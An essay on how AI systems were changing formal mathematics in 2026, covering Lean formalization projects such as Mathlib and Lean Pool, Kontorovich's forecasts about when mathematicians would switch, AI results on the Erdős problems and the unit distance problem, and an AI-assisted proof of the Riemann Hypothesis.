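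The most detailed evidence comes from Ilin and Nugent (2026), in *Sorries Are Not the Hard Part*. They gave Claude Code a formal statement of Grothendieck's vanishing theorem, a graduate-level result in algebraic geometry, along with a textbook proof. In nine active days, Claude Code produced about 5,000 lines with no `sorry`. One of the two, an expert in Lean and Mathlib, then spent a week reviewing the code as a possible library contribution. The reviewer judged only one of the 62 definitions Claude introduced to be properly done.

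One of the bad definitions was a new name for "n is less than the dimension of X". Lean's automatic simplifier works on the form of an expression, so it can miss a simplification when a name hides the inequality. Another defined finitely generated subsheaves only for sheaves of abelian groups, which was all this proof required. Anyone who later needs them for sheaves of rings will have to write a general definition, prove that it agrees with the old one, and transfer every useful theorem to the new one. Ilin and Nugent observe that this can be more work than starting again.

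They turned the review into a checklist, and AI agents spent about two weeks working through it. The agents handled specific requests well, such as removing an unnecessary assumption from a theorem, even when this meant rewriting a lot of code. They rarely found similar problems on their own, and their definitions didn't noticeably improve. This was one project with one reviewer, and it used models from the spring of 2026, so newer models may do better. But a growing library needs good definitions most, and code can compile even when its definitions are poor.

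Mathlib's human reviewers therefore have a lot to do. At its average pace from 2019 to 2025, Mathlib would take about 40 years to add as many lines as the Fermat proof contains. Nobody needs to merge all of that code, but experts would still have to spend time picking out the useful parts and rewriting them.

Some people have stopped trying to fit everything into Mathlib. Lean Pool, which Ilin runs, collects finished formalizations and uses AI agents to maintain them. When Ilin described it in a paper, it held 211 projects and about 3.2 million lines. AI wrote 102 of the projects, people wrote 70, and the other 39 are mixed. Ilin wrote one page of the paper himself and left almost all the rest to AI. Automated checks reject any `sorry` or extra axiom, and Lean Pool has also used language models to check whether theorems match their descriptions. One Lean upgrade broke 97 of 191 projects,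 and agents had to repair them. Tau Ceti, another library outside Mathlib, uses similar checks and also rejects changes that make the code too slow.

Whether these collections count towards ε depends on who uses them. People will struggle to find their way around millions of lines of overlapping definitions. AI agents can keep searching for much longer, and Ilin and Nugent accept that even untidy code could be useful to agents. Unlike most abandoned code, the projects in Lean Pool have been kept working together through six upgrades. But two projects can still define the same object differently, so someone has to connect the definitions before a theorem from one project applies in the other.

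### When mathematicians would switch

Kontorovich expects nearly all mathematicians to start working formally once the formalization factor falls below 1. An older measure, the de Bruijn factor, divides the number of lines in a formal proof by the number in the ordinary proof, and common estimates range from 4 to 10. Kontorovich argues that line counts no longer measure effort, because software can write thousands of lines quickly. The Fermat proof supports his argument. If Buzzard's "thousands of pages" means 5,000 pages of 40 lines each, the proof's de Bruijn factor is about 67, yet Claude needed only 11 days.

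The formalization factor compares time instead, including the time spent on discovery. Suppose, with invented figures, that a result takes 12 months to discover and 2 months to write up. At a factor of 10, the lower of Kontorovich's guesses for 2025, the formal route would take 140 months, or almost 12 years. If AI cut the formalization to one month, the formal route would take 13 months, for a factor of 13/14, or 0.93. But mathematicians will presumably still want a paper that people can read, and adding 2 months to write it raises the ratio to 15/14, slightly above 1. Faster formalization alone therefore brings the ratio close to 1, but it will fall clearly below 1 only if working in Lean also speeds up discovery.

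Kontorovich thinks formal libraries can catch up with new mathematics, and his model is the adoption of LaTeX, the typesetting system based on Donald Knuth's TeX of 1978. Mathematicians used to write papers by hand, give them to secretaries, and wait weeks or months for a typed version to correct. Most found TeX too cumbersome at first. Kontorovich estimates that working in LaTeX became quicker than working by hand around 1990, and nearly everyone soon switched. They also found that a LaTeX file was a good place to organize an unfinished argument. He expects Lean to help in the same way.

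Unlike Lean, TeX never needed a library of existing mathematics, which weakens the comparison. An early TeX user could typeset a formula from any field, but a Lean user can't state a theorem until someone has defined the objects in it. Kontorovich's first of four conditions for the switch is a comprehensive Mathlib, and he adds that AI must learn to write polished code for it. His other conditions are that the tools become as easy to open as Overleaf (the website where many people write LaTeX), that AI takes over the tedious parts of formalization, and that the benefits arrive during the research, for example by catching a mistake before someone builds on it.

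AI made the most progress on the tedious parts in 2026. It did in five days what the sphere packing team had expected to take six months. Ilin and Nugent put their Claude usage at about $13,000 at list prices, although they paid for a $200 subscription. Neither figure includes their expert's week of review. Buzzard wonders whether Anthropic spent more on Fermat than his £1 million. The effort needed for one part of formalization is falling fast. But these projects formalized proofs that people already had, so they don't measure the formalization factor or show whether Lean speeds up discovery.

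Kontorovich's estimate of 5 to 10 years for Mathlib to cover many core areas looks harder to meet. He writes that formal libraries must grow by orders of magnitude. Even tenfold growth, to 20 million lines, would require Mathlib to sustain a rate of 46% a year for 5 years or 23% for 10. Its average rate from 2019 to 2025 was 46%, but if it instead keeps adding 320,000 lines a year, it will have only about 3.6 million lines in late 2030 and 5.2 million in late 2035. AI can easily write the missing lines, so the estimate depends mainly on whether Mathlib's maintainers find a faster way to review them. Lean Pool and similar projects could reach the necessary size much sooner, but size alone is not enough.

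The LaTeX story also suggests another outcome. Mathematicians gave up their secretaries because typing their own papers was faster than waiting. If AI can formalize a finished paper in a few days, mathematicians can delegate again and have much less reason to learn Lean. On Kontorovich's view, they would still need to read the formal statements, but that takes much less skill than doing research in Lean. Formal proofs could then become routine while most mathematicians keep working in ordinary language, which is closer to what Szegedy expects than to what Kontorovich forecasts.

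## Which open problems AI would solve, and what is left for mathematicians

Kontorovich's remaining forecasts are about which theorems AI will prove, in Lean or otherwise. Some problems look deep for years and then turn out not to be. He expects AI to find many more of these, because it can try combinations of techniques from distant fields that no person has the stamina to work through. That would leave the truly hard problems, and he wrote that he "fully" expected the Riemann Hypothesis to be among them.

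His example of a hidden easy problem is the finite field Kakeya conjecture, which Zeev Dvir proved in 2008. When arithmetic is done with remainders on division by a prime q, n-dimensional space has only qⁿ points and every line has q. A Kakeya set contains a whole line in every direction. The conjecture says that for each dimension n, such a set fills at least a fixed fraction of the space, however large q is.

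In its now standard form, Dvir's proof starts by supposing that the set is small. A polynomial in n variables of degree at most q − 1 has

q(q + 1)…(q + n − 1)/n!

coefficients. If the set has fewer points than that, there are more coefficients to choose than conditions to meet, so some nonzero polynomial P of degree at most q − 1 equals zero at every point of the set. Now pick any direction v. The set contains a line a + tv, and along it P becomes a polynomial in t with degree at most q − 1 but q zeros. That is too many, so all its coefficients are 0. The leading one is the value at v of the highest-degree part of P. Since v was arbitrary, the highest-degree part is zero everywhere, which is impossible for a nonzero polynomial of degree less than q. A Kakeya set therefore has at least qⁿ/n! points. In a 5-by-5 plane, the exact formula gives at least 15 of the 25.

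Leading experts had spent years on partial results, but Dvir's argument takes about a page of undergraduate algebra. It fits only part of Kontorovich's explanation, because Dvir needed just one idea that specialists hadn't tried, not unusual stamina.

### The Erdős problems

Other problems stay open because hardly anyone has looked at them. Paul Erdős posed more than a thousand problems, and Thomas Bloom keeps a database of them. In December 2025 Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, ran Aletheia, a research agent built on Google's Gemini, on all 700 problems that the database then listed as open. Aletheia checked its own answers, and 212 passed. People graded those, with these results:

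| Outcome | Problems |
| --- | --- |
| No answer that passed Aletheia's own check | 488 |
| Too ambiguous to grade | 12 |
| Fundamentally flawed answer | 137 |
| Correct answer to a misread or badly stated problem | 50 |
| Correct answer, but a solution already existed | 8 |
| Correct and apparently new answer | 5 |

Two of the five new answers settle a whole problem, and three settle part of one. The experts on the team thought none deserved its own paper. The team had earlier counted nine new answers, but the number fell as they searched the literature. One problem was nearly the same as a question from China's 2012 Olympiad selection test, and a 1981 paper had answered another in a passing remark. Checking the proofs in Lean would not have caught the 50 misreadings.

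Feng and colleagues conclude that these problems had stayed open "through obscurity rather than difficulty". That supports Kontorovich, but the results were modest. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against reading the 13 meaningful answers out of 700 as a success rate, since most of the 13 were existing solutions and problems listed as "open" in the database may already have been solved.

In July 2026 Kontorovich was more generous, telling Quanta Magazine that if AI is given 1,000 problems, even a 1% success rate produces 10 good papers, which he called a fantastic year for a mathematician. Aletheia's rate of new answers was close to that, at 0.7%, but its answers weren't good papers. He also left out the work of checking the misses. People had to grade about 40 answers for each new one they found, the same burden that led him to reject the imaginary system that produces 100 papers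 a day.

### Problems that experts had worked on

The unit distance problem is well known. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly 1 apart. In a square grid with spacing 1, most points have 4 neighbours at that distance, which makes about 2n pairs. With spacing 1/5, most points have 12, because 25 equals 3² + 4² as well as 5² + 0², and the total rises to about 6n. Finer grids can give more pairs per point, but the number grows very slowly. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better: for any fixed δ > 0, the number of pairs stays below n^(1+δ) once n is large enough.

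In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved this conjecture. For some fixed δ, there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with more than n^(1+δ) pairs. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, calls this result the first time an LLM resolved a somewhat famous problem. Kontorovich said that many people had worked on it and made significant progress towards the conjectured exponent, which turned out to be wrong.

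He was most interested that, a week later, people used the new ideas to disprove the sum-product conjecture. The numbers from 1 to 10 have only 19 different sums of two numbers (a number may pair with itself) but 42 different products. The ten powers of two from 1 to 512 have 19 products but 55 sums. Erdős and Endre Szemerédi conjectured that no large set has both few sums and few products, and that for n numbers at least one of the counts grows almost as fast as n². Kontorovich credits the disproof to humans. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) lists the conjecture in a table of AI-assisted claims, so the people who disproved it probably had some help from AI.

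"Easy but overlooked" is a poor description of the unit distance problem. According to Quanta Magazine, Tim Gowers, a Fields medallist at Cambridge, observed that OpenAI's model had used "some highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans". By July, Kontorovich was describing the easy problems more loosely, as ones that existing techniques can solve if someone with the right background bothers to look. The unit distance problem fits that description, but in hindsight so do most solved problems, except those that needed a new theory, so every AI success could end up counting in the forecast's favour.

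Kontorovich was right to forecast "many" successes. In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which, like the Riemann Hypothesis, had a million-dollar prize. On October 6 it released hundreds of papers at once. Williams counts 706 significant results, while another count gives 377.

These successes don't settle whether AI was only solving famous problems that happened to suit it. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI safety advocate Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thought this was a reasonable question until November. A fair test needs a problem that people had named in advance as hard, and Kontorovich had named one.

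### The Riemann Hypothesis

In August 2026 his forecast still looked good. Anthropic reported that Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, had asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it coordinated about 60 copies of itself for a day and a half while he sent messages such as "keep going". It didn't find a proof, but it improved a related result. Mathematicians had already shown that at least 41.6% of the nontrivial zeros have real part 1/2, in the limit as one counts more of them, and Claude raised this lower bound to 67.2%.

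It did so by combining recent work on the spacing of zeros with a 2000 paper by Enrico Bombieri. The new step bounds the rank of a quadratic form, meaning the number of its nonzero eigenvalues. The standard inequality of this type says that if those eigenvalues are λ₁, …, λᵣ, then

(λ₁ + … + λᵣ)² ≤ r · (λ₁² + … + λᵣ²),

so anyone who can calculate the two sums gets a minimum for r. In Claude's form, zeros on the line give positive directions and zeros off it give negative ones, and Claude handled both together. This is the kind of find that Kontorovich had predicted, a new combination of existing techniques. It didn't bring a proof much closer, because even a share of 100% would allow exceptions, provided they were rare enough. Anthropic did not expect the techniques to lead to one, and Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* judged the hypothesis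 no closer to a solution than a week earlier.

Three months later Levent Alpöge released the proof. He had planned since his student days to work on the problem and had tried to learn every tool that might be relevant. According to Mowshowitz, the timeline Alpöge published runs from October 6, when OpenAI released the result it starts with, to November 16, so this argument took 41 days.

Alpöge built on a method that Sergei Stepanov had used for a simpler relative of the hypothesis, about equations over finite fields. It works a little like Dvir's proof. To show that a curve has few points, Stepanov constructs a function that is zero to a high order m at all of them, as xᵐ is at x = 0. A function of degree D can have at most D/m such zeros, so a large m gives a strong bound. Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to this order. Alpöge saw how to combine two ideas in a simplified setting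 and steered the work towards a similar situation for the primes. Claude then suggested imitating a high order with a long chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. It proposed using about √X lifts for a sum over primes up to X. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", and admitted he was no expert in much of the mathematics it used.

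According to *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), the theta lifts and other tools show that a certain sum over primes stays below about x^(1/2+9ε) on very long stretches, for any small ε. A zero with real part β greater than 1/2 would push the sum up to about x^β somewhere on such a stretch, so no such zero exists. Nontrivial zeros come in pairs, s and 1 − s, so a zero with real part less than 1/2 would require another with real part greater than 1/2. All nontrivial zeros must therefore have real part exactly 1/2.

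Software certified the proof within a day, but people could hardly read it. One expert told Quanta Magazine that Alpöge's written outline "reads like it was written by an insane person", and that the Lean code was the only reason to take it seriously. Alpöge announced that the written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, but said three days later that this figure had been a joke. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, puts the real length at 60,000 pages. Alpöge also guessed that most of the material was unnecessary.

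He seems to have been right about that. The compact edition by Luke Sernau and colleagues has 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original's length, and they also posted a more readable one of 300,000 lines. Rubinstein has been writing a guide for number theorists with help from Claude and two other AI systems. By November 22 it had 265 pages and still relied on 13 statements that it did not fully prove. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes how hundreds of people crowded into a lecture theatre in Cambridge on December 1 to hear Thorne, a number theorist, talk about the proof.

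### How formidable it was

The forecast failed about 14 months after Kontorovich wrote it. Others had also thought a proof this soon was unlikely. Terence Tao had recently guessed that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, according to Williams. Skilled forecasters gave a 10% chance that any further million-dollar problem would be solved by the end of 2026. Just before the announcement, the forecast on Metaculus was still 2035. Claude itself put the chance of a proof within 40 days at 0.05%.

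Kontorovich could fairly reply that the Riemann Hypothesis was still formidable by comparison. OpenAI's model produced most of the October results from a single prompt, while Claude failed to solve the Riemann Hypothesis in August and then seems to have needed Alpöge's expert guidance. But that doesn't make the forecast right, because few readers would call a problem formidable for AI if one mathematician and an AI system could solve it in 41 days, after everyone else had failed since 1859. It is also unclear how much of Alpöge's guidance was necessary, since nobody has published an attempt by the same model without him.

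The problem may also look easier as the proof gets shorter. At the usual 4 to 10 lines of Lean per line of ordinary proof, and 40 lines to a page, the compact edition corresponds to about 190 to 475 pages. That would be long but not extraordinary for number theory, and some of it is background that Mathlib lacked. It is still far longer than Dvir's one-page proof, but if people keep simplifying it, Kontorovich's example of a truly hard problem could end up closer to his hidden easy ones than he imagined.

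### What is left for mathematicians

Kontorovich hoped that the "heroic mathematician" would survive in new forms, with people choosing the problems, noticing when distant areas might connect, and supplying the ideas that guide an automated search. Alpöge did all three, so the Riemann proof is good evidence that this role existed in November 2026. It is weaker evidence that the role will last, because Claude supplied some of the most surprising connections. In August, Claude had already combined separate lines of research when Sumner contributed only the choice of problem and encouragement.

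Gowers predicted in 2000 that such a role would be temporary. He imagined a conversation, two or three decades later, in which a computer helps a mathematician without doing anything especially clever. This would begin a golden age of collaboration, though perhaps a short one. After that, only a few outstanding mathematicians might find proofs that computers could not, and eventually mathematicians would just learn to use theorem-proving machines well. Kontorovich quotes this and says he is more optimistic. Alpöge's partnership with Claude looks like Gowers's golden age, but with a much cleverer computer than he described. The October results look more like his last stage, since someone who types one prompt and receives a proof is mostly operating a machine. Both happened in the same autumn, which suggests that the golden age could be brief.

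Tao wants mathematicians to change what they reward. In his public lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, quoted in *After the heroes* (McBurnett 2026), he argued for putting less emphasis on being the first to prove something and more on "proof digestion", which means explaining, refereeing and publishing a proof, and eventually finding the right version of it. The Riemann proof is the case most relevant to this proposal, because Lean settled whether the theorem was true before anyone could explain the argument. Kevin Buzzard said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". The race to be first also hurt Alessandro Masullo, who had spent over a decade on his own approach. Landymore reports that Alpöge's announcement forced him to release his draft early.

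AI may take over the work of digesting proofs too, as Rubinstein's use of it for his guide suggests. Akshay Venkatesh of the Institute for Advanced Study sees a role for mathematicians that doesn't depend on their being better at this than AI. He told Quanta Magazine that he thinks of mathematics as storytelling, with proofs as part of the grammar, and hopes that AI will lead mathematicians to value human understanding more. De Toffoli and Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, arguing that a proof must give people understanding to count as a proof. This mostly redefines the word, because mathematicians can still rely on the theorem. Venkatesh's more modest claim is about what is worth doing, so the Riemann proof can't confirm or refute it, though the proof is a vivid example of knowing that something is true without understanding it.

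The easy problems may matter more for the profession than the famous ones. At the July recording, a graduate student worried that AI would take the easy problems on which beginners build their confidence. Ravi Vakil shared the worry. A good first project used to be extending a known theorem to a slightly different case, and AI can now do that. Kontorovich answered that such projects were always meant to teach the student how the original theorem works, and that students can still learn this when AI can already produce the answer. Venkatesh recalled arriving at graduate school, meeting people who were much better at mathematics than he was, and deciding that he was happy to spend his life on it anyway.
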